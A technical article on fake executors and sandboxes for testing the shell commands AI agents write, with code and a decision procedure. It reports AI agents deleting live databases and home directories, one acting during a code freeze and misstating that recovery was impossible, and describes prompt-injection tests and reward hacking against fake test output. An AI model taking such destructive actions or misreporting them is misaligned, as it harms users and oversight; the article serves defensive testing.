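# Fake Executors for Shell Commands Issued by AI Models

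## How a model's shell command reaches a machine, and where a fake can stand in

A fake executor is software that answers an AI model's shell commands without running them. A shell is the program behind a terminal window. It takes a line of text such as `ls`, which lists the files in the current directory, and starts the programs the line calls for. Many AI models now install packages, test code and search files by writing the same shell commands a person would type. They can also delete a directory or send a private file to a stranger this way. Testers often want to see which commands a model writes, and what it does with the answers, without letting the commands take effect.

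A language model takes in text and produces text, but it doesn't run commands itself. The harness is the software around the model that reads its requests, carries them out and returns the results. The executor is an ordinary function in the harness that receives a command and returns its outcome. Whoever controls the harness can replace that function with a fake one.

### One command, there and back

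Anthropic's *Bash tool*, the guide to the shell tool for its Claude models, contains a complete example. An application sends Claude a user's request, "List all Python files in the current directory", along with a short declaration that a tool named `bash` is available. Claude replies with a sentence for the user and a tool call, which is a request written as labelled text with an identifier, the tool's name and the command `ls *.py`. The reply also includes a stop reason, `tool_use`, which signals to the harness that the model needs a result before it can continue.

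At this point the command is only a string inside a message. The harness extracts it and passes it to the executor, which in Anthropic's sample code is a few lines of Python around a single long-lived bash process (bash is a common shell on Linux). The executor writes the command into that process, followed by an instruction to print a unique marker line. It then collects the output until the marker appears, because the process stays open and gives no other sign that a command has finished. This is the only step in which a real program runs on a real machine.

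The harness then puts the collected text, here the file names `analysis.py` and `process_data.py`, into a result block with the identifier of the original call. It adds the block to the conversation and sends the conversation back to Claude, which either requests another command or answers the user. The cycle repeats as long as the stop reason is `tool_use`.

Providers differ in what they include in a command's result, and a fake has to match the expected format. A command-line program normally produces ordinary output, error text and an exit code, a number that is zero for success. Anthropic's sample merges output and error text into one stream and drops the exit code, though the harness can flag a failed call as an error. In OpenAI's *Shell*, the guide to that company's equivalent tool, the harness returns output and error text along with an outcome, and OpenAI asks developers to preserve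 the output of failed commands so that the model can work out how to recover. Microsoft's sample executor for the same tool has a separate field for a timeout. pkg.go.dev's *shell* (2026), a small Go package that is no longer in the latest version of its module, also reports to the model how long each command took, so a fake that appeared to finish a large software build instantly would look odd even if its text were convincing.

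The exact place for the substitution is easiest to find in OpenAI's *Local shell*, a guide to an older tool that OpenAI now marks as outdated. OpenAI states there that its service only returns instructions and does not execute them. The sample loop contains one call, `subprocess.run`, that starts a process. A developer who replaces that call with a function returning prepared text has a fake executor, and the rest of the loop works as before. In Anthropic's sample the same change falls on a method named `execute_command`, and the smallest possible fake is two lines long:

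```python
def execute_command(self, command):
    return "analysis.py\nprocess_data.py\n"
```

Replacing the real shell with a fake does not change the model. The request can also stay identical, since Anthropic's declaration of the tool consists of a type and a name, and neither depends on what happens to the command afterwards. The swap can affect the model only through the results. Because the model chooses each command based on the last result, one wrong result can lead to a series of commands that it would never have issued with a real shell.

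Some libraries let developers supply the code that runs the command, and that code can be a fake. The Go package defines an executor as anything with a `Run` operation that takes a command and a time limit and returns the outcome. The developer chooses whether the implementation is local, sandboxed or remote. LangChain, a widely used set of libraries for building applications on language models, accepts an `execute` function for Anthropic's tool, which takes a command and returns text.

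Other tools run commands in a hosted environment, so the developer's code never handles them and can't pass them to a fake executor. OpenAI will, on request, run a model's commands in containers on its own infrastructure. OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, has a shell tool with no client-side mode, so every command runs on a hosted machine.

### The vocabulary of software testing

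Programmers were faking shells years before language models began to write commands. Chromium (2014), the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes tests for code that controls Android phones through shell commands, and the tests run without a phone. The code checks whether it has administrator rights by sending `ls /root`, and it should treat the fake answer `foo` as a yes and "Permission denied" as a no. Other tests simulate a phone starting up by giving prepared answers to a sequence of commands. They include cases that would be tedious to arrange with real hardware, such as a phone that never reports that it has finished starting and then stops responding.

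The usual names for such stand-ins come from Gerard Meszaros, a software consultant. Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, calls all of them test doubles, after the stunt doubles of the film industry. A test double has to offer the same interface as the component it replaces, but it need not behave exactly like it. Meszaros recommends one where the real component is slow or unavailable, where it has unwanted side effects, or where it will not produce the result that a test needs. He distinguishes several kinds:

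- A stub returns answers fixed in advance. A shell stub might answer every `git push` with "Permission denied", whatever the state of the repository. Meszaros calls a stub that injects errors a saboteur, and it is a cheap way to learn what a model does after a refusal.
- A spy returns answers too, but also records the calls. A shell spy could reply to everything with empty output and keep a list, which the tester searches afterwards for `rm`, the command that deletes files.
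- A mock holds a list of expected calls and fails the test when the actual calls differ. Chromium's tests use mocks: if the code sends anything other than `ls /root`, or sends nothing, the test fails.
- A fake has a working implementation, much simpler than the real one. A shell fake might hold a list of names in memory, to which `mkdir` (make a directory) adds an entry and which `ls` prints.

Meszaros and his colleagues once replaced a whole database with tables in memory, and their tests ran 50 times faster. Batchelder (2007), in *XUnit patterns*, quotes the programmer Martin Fowler's definition, by which a fake like this takes a shortcut that usually makes it unsuitable for production use. The Clean Code Blog (2014) gives the example of a login check that admits anyone named Bob. It also classes simulators as fakes and warns that fakes can become extremely complicated.

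Mocks are poorly suited to testing an AI model's shell commands. Meszaros advises using a mock only when the tester can predict most or all of the arguments beforehand, but a model asked to count the lines of a file may run `wc -l`, print the file and count them, or write a short Python script. A spy works better because the tester checks the calls after the session ends. A fake also works better because it doesn't require a fixed sequence of calls.

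Meszaros uses "fixture" to mean everything that a test sets up before it begins. For shell commands, the useful unit is smaller, either a command paired with the result to return or a starting set of files. People use these terms loosely. Meszaros notes that they often say "mock" for what he calls a stub, or even for a fake, and LangChain treats "fake" and "fixture" as synonyms. "Fake executor" is broader than Meszaros's "fake" because it covers every executor that returns a result without starting the requested program, including a plain stub.

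LangChain's guide to unit tests also describes the opposite substitution, in which the developer replaces the model with a script of prepared replies, including tool calls, and tests the rest of the application. A fake executor replaces the machine and keeps the model real. Meszaros warns against replacing the part being tested, which he says is a common beginner's mistake, so someone testing a model can fake the shell but not the model.

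Working examples tend to mix these roles. To test an app installer, Android's developers wrote a small program that replaces the phone's shell and passes commands to a simulated device. The device can record commands, as a spy does, and interpret them. It can also report whether a file exists and which user is active, and a test can change the active user partway through.

### From a canned reply to a real shell

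Executors for a model's commands range from a fixed reply to an actual machine. The line `mkdir a; ls` shows the differences. It creates a directory named `a` and then lists the current directory. If the current directory started out empty, a real shell prints only `a`.

1. One canned reply comes from a function that ignores the command and returns a constant. It takes a minute to write, and it is enough for a test that ends with the model's first command. Answer to `mkdir a; ls`: whatever the constant is, perhaps `analysis.py`.
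2. A table of fixtures pairs commands with results, and a matcher, the rule that decides which fixture answers a given command, looks up each command as it arrives. For anything outside the table the safe policy is to fail closed, which means to refuse the command and never run it for real. Answer: `a` if the author foresaw this line; otherwise a refusal, which a strict matcher will give even if `mkdir a` and `ls` each have an entry of their own.
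3. A stateful fake keeps track of what earlier commands would have changed, so that later answers agree with them. Its author writes a little code for each command it supports. Answer: `a`, provided that the code splits the line at the semicolon.
4. A simulated shell interprets the shell's language itself, over virtual files, and never calls the operating system's shell. Semicolons, pipes and variables work to the extent that its authors have implemented them. Answer: `a`, and a repeat of the line would bring an error about the existing directory before the listing.
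5. A model-simulated shell is a language model that someone has prompted or trained to write what a terminal would show. It can produce a reply to any command, including those nobody foresaw, but it has no files behind the reply, only the text of the session so far. Answer: very probably `a`, though an invented file may appear beside it, and the next run may differ.
6. An isolated real shell is an ordinary shell inside a container, a virtual machine or a set of operating-system rules that limit what its processes can reach. OpenAI's hosted containers, which run the Debian version of Linux and have no outgoing network access by default, are one example. Answer: `a`, and the directory exists, inside the container.

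Everything except the canned reply can return a correct `a` here, so one right answer is poor evidence of what produced it. A less obvious follow-up such as `stat a`, which reports the directory's size, owner and timestamps, distinguishes them faster. A table will probably have no entry for it, and a stateful fake will probably have no code to handle it, while a model-simulated shell will invent plausible figures. How much this matters to a builder depends on which commands the model is likely to write. Meszaros describes a popular strategy of starting with a fake that supports one specific set of tests and extending it if it proves useful. That is sensible here too, because each step along the range takes more work.

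### Preventing effects and confining them

The isolated real shell runs the program and confines its effects, whereas all the fakes above it in the list prevent effects by never starting the program.

Suppose a model writes `rm -rf project`, which deletes a directory and all its contents. A fake executor returns empty output and a zero exit code, as the real command would, but no `rm` process runs and no files are deleted. In a container, a real `rm` runs and deletes the container's files. The operator can replace the container, so the loss is small if its isolation holds and nobody has connected anything valuable to it. Developers can give an OpenAI container access to chosen internet domains, but OpenAI warns that attackers may use an approved domain to receive stolen data.

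Running the program can also test code that the model has just written, which a fake cannot do. If the model calls `pytest`, a program that runs tests on Python code, the container's output shows whether the new code works. A fixture can only return an answer that somebody prepared before the code existed.

A filter in front of a real shell belongs to neither method, because any command that passes it runs in full. Anthropic's guide includes a filter that permits nine commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, and checks for operators that chain commands together. Anthropic describes it as a tripwire for obvious mistakes and names isolation as the real control, because the check misses an operator with no space before it, as in `cat data.txt|grep x`. For the same reason, `ls x; mkdir a` would pass the check and create a directory, though `mkdir` is not on the list.

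An executor labelled "fake" may still run real programs. Android's fake shell first looks for the requested program on the simulated device's file system. If the program is there, the shell records the command and runs the program on the machine that runs the tests. If it is missing, the simulated device answers instead. This is reasonable for an installer's tests, since some of the programs may be the ones under test. But if a model wrote the commands, the shell would carry out any command that used a program it found on that file system.

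## Choosing between a fake executor and an isolated real shell

### Three accidents with real commands

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a web application on Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes code for its users, when the agent deleted his live database. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reported that this happened during a code freeze, when no changes were allowed. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* cites screenshots from Lemkin in which the agent gives the command as `npm run db:push`. `npm run` starts whatever script the project has stored under that name, so nobody can tell from the command alone what it will do to the data. The agent's replies led Lemkin to believe that he could not undo the deletion. However, The Stack found a rollback feature in Replit's documentation that covers database changes,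 and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit recovered the data.

A fake executor could not have helped Lemkin, because he wanted a working application and it would have built nothing. He needed a second database for the agent to experiment on. Replit's help pages describe separating development and production data in this way.

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost files in the same month while using Gemini CLI, Google's coding assistant for the terminal. He had asked it to rename a directory and move the contents into a new sub-directory. According to his report, recorded in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1178*, the assistant ran `mkdir` to create the destination, and when the command failed, it moved the files as though the directory existed. Moving a file to a directory that does not exist can rename the file instead, so that each move overwrites the result of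 the previous one. All but one of the files were lost this way.

A fake executor could not have moved Gupta's files, but Google could have used one beforehand to test the model. A stub that returns an error for every `mkdir` takes a few lines to write, and it shows whether a model still tries to move files after the failure. A fake that always reports success would not reveal this fault.

*Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026) describes an accident that a fake executor could have prevented. Sebastien Guillemot, a developer, had asked Claude to deal with the temporary files that agents leave in the `/tmp` directory. Claude wrote a deletion script that was supposed to refuse any path outside `/tmp`, and tested it on his home directory, which holds his own files. Guillemot says the guard failed and the script deleted his files. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing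 deletion safeguards* reports instead that the guard correctly rejected the home directory, but the cleanup step after the test reused the same variable and deleted the directory. Guillemot recovered most of the data from copies elsewhere.

The test only had to establish which path the script would pass to `rm`. A spy in place of `rm` would have recorded the path without deleting anything, as long as the cleanup step also called the spy. A container with a disposable home directory would have been even better, because the script had to handle symbolic links (files that point to other locations), and a real file system is the best place to see how those behave.

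Isolation would probably have limited other losses of this kind. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that its GPT-5.6 model had deleted users' files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads work on the company's coding tool Codex, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the deletions occurred most often when users had given the model full access and turned off the sandbox, the operating-system rules that normally confine it. The model then tried to point `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, at a temporary directory, and deleted the real home directory by mistake. This is the company's own account of a few cases, but it supports the same conclusion as the others: people who want work done need real commands, and confinement limits what a bad command can destroy.

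### What five jobs need

Tests of the harness's own code check whether it extracts commands correctly, packages the results and handles timeouts. They need the real harness, but the model can be a script of prepared tool calls, as in LangChain's guide. Developers disagree about whether the executor should also be real. Phoenix, in *Mock the LLM, Keep the Tools Real*, advises faking only the model's choice of tool calls and letting every tool run. Each test of his slideshow generator took ninety seconds and cost money with a live model, but took a few tens of milliseconds with scripted calls and real tools. He objects to faking the tools too, because the tests would then still pass if a change to the slide layout broke the rendering.

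Phoenix wrote his own tools, and they were likely to contain faults. A shell mostly runs programs that other people wrote, such as `ls`, and a harness developer learns little by testing those again. The code around the shell does need testing, for example the code in Anthropic's sample that uses a marker line to detect the end of a command's output. A few tests should run that code against a real bash process with harmless commands such as `echo`. The rest can use a stub, which can also produce a timeout or garbled text on demand. Phoenix makes a similar exception for tools that are too slow or expensive or that affect outside services. Any step in his scripts can include a prepared output, which his harness checks against the format the tool declares.

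Phoenix's arrangement uses a scripted model and real tools, so a passing test shows that the software handles one particular sequence of calls. He points out that it does not show whether a real model would ever produce that sequence, which he measures separately with live calls. With a real model and a fake shell, the tester learns which commands the model writes after seeing certain results, but not whether those commands work. If the model and the shell are both fake, the tester learns whether the harness passes messages along.

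Replaying a known agent run is the easiest job for a fake. For example, a developer may want to replay a run that ended badly after changing the code that shortens long outputs. Only the changed code has to be real. The command results can come from recordings, which are fixtures captured from the original run. Running the old commands again would be a poor replay, because files and package versions have changed since, and it would repeat any deletions. If the developer replays the model's replies too, the run repeats exactly. A live model may issue a command that the recording lacks. The fake should then fail closed, which shows the developer where the two runs diverge. To learn what would have happened next, the developer needs an isolated real shell and a copy of the starting files.

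Measuring whether a model attempts a harmful command requires the real model, but often not a real shell. Suppose a model reads a planted message asking for a private key, then writes a command that sends the key to a stranger. The spy's log already contains the attempt, so running the command would cause harm without improving the measurement. A table of fixtures or a stateful fake works here, as long as it has enough prepared files for the task to make sense.

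In *AgentCanary*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue against mocked replies in security tests. AgentCanary places agents in a sandbox with real tools and prepared inboxes, web pages and virtual financial accounts, and it preserves changes from one step to the next. They argue that the harm an agent does consists of side effects, such as altered files or payments, so a test of a long attack must let those effects unfold. For example, text on a web page might lead an agent to write a false rule into its notes and follow that rule a day later. If a fake executor answers the write command with a canned reply, the rule isn't saved and the second half of the attack never takes place. A stateful fake can save the rule if the agent writes it with `echo`, but probably not if the agent uses a Python script.

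Their argument applies more strongly to harm than to attempts. A tester could not have learned from a log entry reading `npm run db:push` whether Lemkin's data survived, and would have had to run the script to find out. AgentCanary also scores whether an agent recognised an attack separately from whether damage followed. Across twelve models, agents that caused no damage had often failed to recognise the attack. A log without harmful commands is therefore weak evidence that an agent recognised an attack, whether the shell was fake or real.

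Fakes are less suitable for training an agent, where an isolated real shell is the sensible default. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever earned a high score, so whatever decides the score has to be real. For example, if a coding task counts as solved when the tests pass and a fake answers `pytest` with "12 passed", the model is rewarded for calling `pytest` whether or not it has repaired the code. A fake can serve for a narrow skill that can be judged from the commands alone, such as asking the user for help after "Permission denied" instead of looking for a way around the refusal. Even then, the model may learn the fake's peculiarities along with the skill, so the builder should vary the file names and error texts.

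Some products give a model a shell only so that it can search and transform a user's files, for example to find every contract that mentions a certain date. The model needs real answers from real files, but it doesn't need the real programs, because other code can perform the well-defined operations of `grep`, which searches text, and `sort`. A simulated shell over a virtual copy of the files is therefore suitable. A table of fixtures would not work, because nobody knows the user's files in advance, and a model-simulated shell might invent a contract. The alternative is a real shell with limited rights to the files. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* describes read-only access and an overlay, which stores the agent's changes in a separate layer that the operator can inspect and then apply or discard.

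### Comparing the executors

| Executor | Side effects | Repeatability | Speed | Commands covered | Upkeep | What a result is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canned reply or table of fixtures | None | Exact | Almost instant | Those the author foresaw | A new entry for each command; old entries go stale | Which commands the model wrote |
| Stateful fake | None outside its own memory | Exact | Almost instant | Those with code behind them | Grows with every command | What the model did over several steps |
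| Simulated shell | Changes to virtual files | Exact, apart from clocks and random numbers | Usually fast | Those its authors implemented | Falls mostly on its authors | Correct output, within its range |
| Model-simulated shell | None | May vary from run to run | As slow as a model's reply | Any, without a guarantee | Little | What the model did after plausible text |
| Isolated real shell | Real, inside the boundary | Good from a fixed starting point; networks and clocks vary | The program's own time plus overhead | Every installed program | Software updates and the boundary itself | Whether the commands worked |

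Speed is a strong reason to choose a fake shell only when the commands themselves are slow, as in a long software build. Firecracker, a program that runs small virtual machines, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory, according to Anthropic. At that rate, starting machines for a million training sessions would take at most about 35 hours, or about 20 minutes if a hundred computers shared the work. Phoenix's tests went from taking ninety seconds to taking milliseconds while the tools stayed real, which suggests that the model can account for most of the waiting.

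Some kinds of isolation slow programs down. gVisor, for example, sits between a container and the machine's kernel and handles most of the container's operating system requests itself. By Anthropic's rough figures, it barely slows pure computation, but simple requests take twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files takes 10 to 200 times as long. A simulated shell could well be faster for a job that searches thousands of small documents.

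An isolated shell may also be less isolated than its operator believes. In September 2026 a developer told an agent to work on copies of his files. One copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which are folders that point to another location, and they led back to the originals. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the agent's cleanup followed them and deleted 48,218 live files, though the Reddit post behind the story is no longer online. Credentials can also give an agent access outside its intended environment. In April 2026 a single request from an agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* puts the outage at 30 hours. The trouble began in staging, the company's test environment, but TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude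 wiped a startup's database* explains that access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach production. A container with the same token and network access would have let the request through, whereas a fake executor that received the command would not have run it.

### A decision procedure

1. Decide what the result has to be about. If it is the software around the model, script the model and run the real tools, with prepared outputs for the slow, costly or dangerous ones.
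2. If it is the model's behaviour or a user's work, ask whether anyone will rely on output that nobody could prepare in advance. If not, use a table of fixtures, or a stateful fake where later answers depend on earlier commands. A model-simulated shell is an option where the commands are too varied to foresee and invented details would do no harm.
3. If someone will rely on such output, list the commands that the job needs. A simulated shell is enough if it implements all of them.
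4. Otherwise use an isolated real shell, and keep out of it every credential, directory and network route whose misuse would matter.

A coding assistant that must run a project's test suite needs an isolated real shell. Its users want working code, so the first step does not decide the choice. At the second step, nobody can prepare test results for code that the model has only just written, and an invented failure would lead the model to repair code that works. At the third step, a simulated shell would have to run the project's programming language with all of its libraries, which a simulator built for text commands cannot do.

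How strong the isolation should be depends on whose code the assistant runs. For a developer's own project, operating-system rules or a container slow commands only slightly. For strangers' code, Anthropic rates gVisor and virtual machines as stronger when the operator sets them up correctly, but gVisor may slow a test suite that opens many files. At the lower end of that slowdown, a two-minute suite that spends most of its time opening files would take twenty minutes. In either case, the shell should hold a copy of the project without production passwords, and a disposable database for any tests that need one. The assistant's makers can still use a fake shell for a separate experiment, such as testing whether the model starts deleting tests after `pytest` reports the same failure ten times in a row.

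## Routing every command through the fake

A fake executor stops only the commands that reach it. If another part of the harness can start programs, real commands may run while the tester reads fake results. The builder has to choose where to intercept commands, then look for ways commands could bypass that point.

### Three places to cut in

Suppose a model writes `git push`, which uploads a project's changes to a server. A real executor passes the text to a library function, such as Python's `subprocess.run`, which starts a shell. The shell looks through a list of directories called the search path and runs the first program named `git` that it finds. A builder can replace the executor, the library function or the `git` program with a fake.

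Replacing the executor is the cleanest option because the fake receives the command as the model wrote it, before any process has started. However, the fake misses programs that other code starts without going through the executor.

If a developer wrote the process call directly into the tool, the harness has no separate executor to replace, but a test can replace the library function that the tool calls. Test libraries can swap one function for another while a test runs, which programmers call patching. One of LangChain's tests, reproduced on the code-documentation site Supermodel, patches an internal function named `_launch_subprocess` with one that records the command and returns a dummy object.

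A patch covers only the function it replaces, and most languages have several functions that start programs. Python's *Audit events table*, which lists the actions Python can report to a monitoring function, has separate entries for `subprocess.Popen`, `os.system`, `os.posix_spawn` and others. A patch on `subprocess.run` does not intercept direct calls to any of these. Patching `subprocess.Popen` covers more, because `subprocess.run` relies on it, but `os.system` can still run real commands. If the harness keeps one shell open, as Anthropic's sample code does, the patch would record only the call that starts `bash`, because the model's commands then go to bash as text.

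Substitute programs are useful when the builder can't change the harness at all, for example because it is a finished product. The builder fills a directory with small scripts named after real programs and puts that directory first on the search path. This one stands in for `git`:

```sh
#!/bin/sh
echo "git $*" >> /tmp/calls.log
echo "Everything up-to-date" >&2
```

The fake logs its arguments and prints the message that `git push` gives when there is nothing to upload. It would print the same message for `git status`, so a usable version needs a separate reply for each subcommand.

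This method has the most gaps. The shell consults the search path only for bare names, so `/usr/bin/git push` runs the real program. The shell also carries out built-in commands such as `echo`, `cd` and `kill` itself, and `kill` can stop other processes. Even `> notes.txt`, which names no program, empties `notes.txt`. Any program without a substitute runs for real unless the builder removes the ordinary directories from the search path. Because a real shell interprets every line, this arrangement is a fake executor only in a loose sense.

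### Passing the executor in

The first method takes little code if the harness receives its executor as an argument. Programmers call this dependency injection. In pseudocode:

```
interface Executor:
    run(command) -> Result(output, error_text, exit_code)

class FakeExecutor is an Executor:
    run(command):
        add command to log
        if command is in fixtures:
            return fixtures[command]
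        add command to unexpected
        raise UnexpectedCommand(command)

function run_session(model, executor):      # no default executor
    while the model makes tool calls:
        result = executor.run(call.command)
        send result to the model

fake = FakeExecutor(fixtures = {"ls *.py": Result("analysis.py\n", "", 0)})
run_session(model, fake)
check that fake.unexpected is empty
```

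`run_session` contains no reference to a real shell and works with anything that has a `run` operation. It has no default executor, so a tester who forgets to supply one gets an error immediately. If the default were a real shell, the same mistake would run the model's commands on the tester's machine.

An unexpected command raises an error, which ends the session unless other code catches it. The fake also keeps a list of unexpected commands, and the last line checks that list, so the test fails even if the error was caught.

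### XcodeBuildMCP's three executors

XcodeBuildMCP is a package that lets AI coding agents build and test apps for Apple devices. An agent can use it as a tool server, a separate program that offers tools to a model through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The model requests a tool by name and supplies parameters such as the path of a project, and the server's code composes the shell command. XcodeBuildMCP's tests therefore check the server's code and not the model's choice of commands, but a general shell tool could use the same design.

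The package's test code, *Mock Executors for Testing*, contains functions that create three kinds of fake executor:

- `createMockExecutor` gives a fixed reply. Unless the test specifies something else, the reply is a success with no output and exit code 0. It can also report a failure or throw an error, as a real executor would if the program were missing.
- `createNoopExecutor` throws an error whenever anything calls it, and the message includes the command. It suits tests in which the tool should stop before running anything, for instance because a parameter is missing.
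- `createCommandMatchingMockExecutor` looks commands up in a table. In the example, a screenshot tool runs `xcrun simctl` to capture the screen of a simulated phone and then `sips` to process the image, and each has its own reply. An entry matches if its text appears anywhere in the command. If no entry matches, the executor throws an error that lists the commands it expected.

The fixed reply is the easiest to misuse. An older testing guide for XcodeBuildMCP told developers not to record commands and to judge a command by the tool's response. One of its examples is supposed to check that a build tool handles a path containing a space. The fake returns "BUILD SUCCEEDED" whatever it receives, and the test looks for "Build succeeded" in the response, so it would pass even if the tool cut the path off at the space. The current version of `createMockExecutor` accepts an optional function, `onExecute`,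 that receives each command, so a test can compare it with the expected one. The fake command runner described in *testing library*, a package page on the Dart repository pub.dev, automatically records each command.

XcodeBuildMCP also guards against someone forgetting to supply a fake. The real executor is in the file *Command Utilities*, and other code has to get it by calling `getDefaultCommandExecutor`. This function throws an error if the environment variable `VITEST` or `NODE_ENV` shows that a test is running. (Vitest runs the package's tests.) The guard works well for ordinary unit tests, but if someone started an experiment with a live model from a plain script, neither variable would be set and the function would return the real executor. Leaving out the default executor, as in the pseudocode, works regardless of the environment.

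Throwing an error on an unexpected call has a weakness too, because tool code often catches errors and turns them into replies. The older guide even required tools to return "Error during build" and the details when a program fails to start. The same code could catch the error from a throwing executor, and a test that only expects some kind of failure would then pass. With a live model, the reply also goes to the model. The message from `createNoopExecutor`, that nothing should call this executor "in this test context", would reveal to the model that it is in a test. A fake for model experiments should keep such explanations in its own log and end the session.

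Tests with a fake can't find faults inside the real executor. When XcodeBuildMCP's executor runs a command through a shell, it puts double quotes around arguments with special characters. It escapes quotation marks and backslashes but not dollar signs, and shells still replace variables inside double quotes. If a folder's name contained `$HOME`, the program would receive the name with the path of the user's home directory in place of `$HOME`. This could happen even if the code that composes the command were correct and every test with a fake passed. A few tests that run harmless commands through the real executor would catch the fault.

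The same file shows how a substitute program can fail. When a tool requests `xcodebuild`, Apple's build program, the executor checks whether `/usr/bin/xcrun` exists and, if so, runs it by its full path with `xcodebuild` as an argument. The operating system doesn't search for `xcodebuild` on the search path at this step, so a substitute there would not intercept the call.

### Swapping real backends

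The interface that accepts a fake executor also lets a developer move commands from one real environment to another. Vercel's *Shell Execution with Safety*, a lesson in a course on building coding agents, demonstrates this with `createBashTool`, which takes a backend that runs commands and a list of allowed command prefixes. The backend needs only one operation, `exec`, which takes a command and returns output and an exit code. The course starts with a backend that runs commands on the developer's machine and later switches to a sandbox by changing the backend argument. As an exercise, it suggests a fake backend that returns "(pretend output)" and exit code 0 for every command.

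Vercel's tool replaces empty output with "(no output)", so a fake that returns an empty string produces the same reply as a real command that prints nothing. The tool doesn't pass on the exit code, so if a fake returns exit code 1 and no text, the model receives only "(no output)", with no sign that the command failed.

The filter in Vercel's tool can also distort a measurement because it checks each command before the backend receives it. In the lesson, a request to run `rm -rf node_modules` returns a message that the command needs approval. Suppose a tester plugs in a recording fake to count how often a model tries to delete files. The filter would stop each attempt before it reached the fake, so the tester would count zero. The tester should record commands before the filter or remove the filter for the experiment.

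LangChain has a similar arrangement for a shell that stays open throughout a session. A developer chooses an execution policy, an object that determines how the shell starts and what limits apply to it. Supermodel's *BaseExecutionPolicy Class* shows the code that the policies share, with recommendations for each:

- `HostExecutionPolicy` runs the shell directly on the machine and is for trusted use. LangChain's reference adds that it can limit processor time and memory but does not restrict files or the network, so commands can change anything that the user's account can reach.
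- `CodexSandboxExecutionPolicy` starts the shell inside the sandbox of OpenAI's Codex.
- `DockerExecutionPolicy` runs the shell in a container using Docker, a widely used container program.

Switching between these policies takes one argument, but a fake is harder to add here than in Vercel's example. Each policy has a `spawn` operation that returns a running process instead of a command's result, so a fake policy would have to return an object that behaves like an open shell, accepting lines of text and producing output at the right moments. The `execute` function that LangChain accepts for Anthropic's tool is far more convenient for a fake.

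### Routes around the fake

Even a well-placed fake executor handles only shell commands, and a model may have other ways to affect the machine. The most obvious is a second tool that runs code. With a Python tool, for example, the model can delete a file by calling `os.remove("notes.txt")`, which bypasses the executor and doesn't even start another process. File-editing tools also bypass the executor, though they can do less. XcodeBuildMCP addresses this by putting file operations behind a separate interface with its own fakes, and it has a third interface for programs that stay open and accept input. Its default file fake is suitable only for simple tests, because it reports that no path exists but returns a directory's details for any path.

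Plugin servers are easy to overlook because their code is outside the harness. For example, if a tester replaces an agent's shell with a fake but leaves XcodeBuildMCP connected, then when the model requests a build, the server composes an `xcodebuild` command and runs it with its own real executor. Patching library functions in the harness doesn't prevent this, because the server is a separate process with its own copy of them. The tester has to disconnect such servers or replace them with fakes.

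A model can also get a command past the fake by writing it to a file that is run later. Git, for example, has hooks, which are scripts it runs at certain moments. A model with a real file-editing tool could write a script to `.git/hooks/pre-commit` and, if the tool lets it, mark the file as executable. Nothing happens during the session, but the next time the developer commits a change, git runs the script with the developer's permissions. Scripts in a project's configuration, like the one that `npm run db:push` started in Lemkin's case, work the same way. A fake shell should therefore come with virtual files or a disposable copy of the project, which the tester deletes afterwards without running anything in it.

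Some harnesses start programs themselves, such as `git status` at the start of a session to give the model an overview of the project, or a formatter after each edit. These commands don't come from the model, but the model can influence what they do by changing the project's files. A builder can find them by searching the harness's source code for process calls such as `subprocess`, `os.system` and `spawn`. The XcodeBuildMCP project automated a similar search with a script that checked its code for forbidden ways of faking. A builder can run a script like that before accepting each change to the harness, to catch new direct calls.

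### Checking that no process started

A search of the source code can miss calls inside third-party libraries, so it helps to add a runtime check that fails the test if the harness starts any process. Python and Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) both have features for this.

In Python, the feature is the audit hook, a function that Python calls before certain actions. The hook can record the action or raise an error to prevent it. This one does both:

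```python
import sys

PROCESS_EVENTS = {
    "subprocess.Popen", "os.system", "os.exec", "os.fork",
    "os.forkpty", "os.posix_spawn", "os.spawn", "os.startfile",
    "pty.spawn", "_posixsubprocess.fork_exec", "_winapi.CreateProcess",
}
attempts = []

def watch(event, args):
    if event in PROCESS_EVENTS:
        attempts.append((event, args))
        raise RuntimeError("A process was about to start: " + event)

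sys.addaudithook(watch)
# Run the session with the fake executor here.
assert attempts == []
```

The error stops the process from starting, and the list makes the test fail even if the harness catches the error. The tester must install the hook before the harness starts. If a harness has already opened a long-lived bash process, the commands it sends there cause no event in Python, because bash starts the programs itself.

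A hook sees only the events that Python reports. Python added the event `_posixsubprocess.fork_exec` only in version 3.14. Its `multiprocessing` module, which spreads work over several processes, can start them by calling the function of that name directly, so a hook in an older version may miss them. In 2021, a developer on Python's bug tracker compared audit events to whack-a-mole, arguing that they work as a list of forbidden actions, so any action missing from the list gets through. Libraries written in C can also start programs without triggering any event.

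*Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (2022) added a warning to Python's documentation that audit hooks are unsuitable for building a sandbox and that malicious code can easily disable or bypass them. The rest of the warning, which a forum user quotes in *Built-in security subsystem*, sets minimum conditions for any hook that matters to security. Developers must install the hook from C code before Python starts up, and they must remove or closely watch modules that can change arbitrary memory. The hook above meets neither condition. It can catch a forgotten process call in a harness, but it can't contain Python code written by a model.

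Node.js takes the opposite approach and forbids process creation unless the user allows it:

```
node --permission --allow-fs-read=* --allow-net session-test.js
```

According to Node.js' *Permissions*, the `--permission` flag blocks new processes along with file access, network access and several other features. This command allows file reading, and it allows network access so that the harness can reach a live model. An attempt to start a process fails with the error code `ERR_ACCESS_DENIED`.

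That error does not always fail the test. Vercel's local backend, for example, catches every error from a command and returns the error's text as output. If a test used that backend by mistake, Node.js would block the process, the model would receive "Access to this API has been restricted", and the session would continue. The test should therefore search the results for that message.

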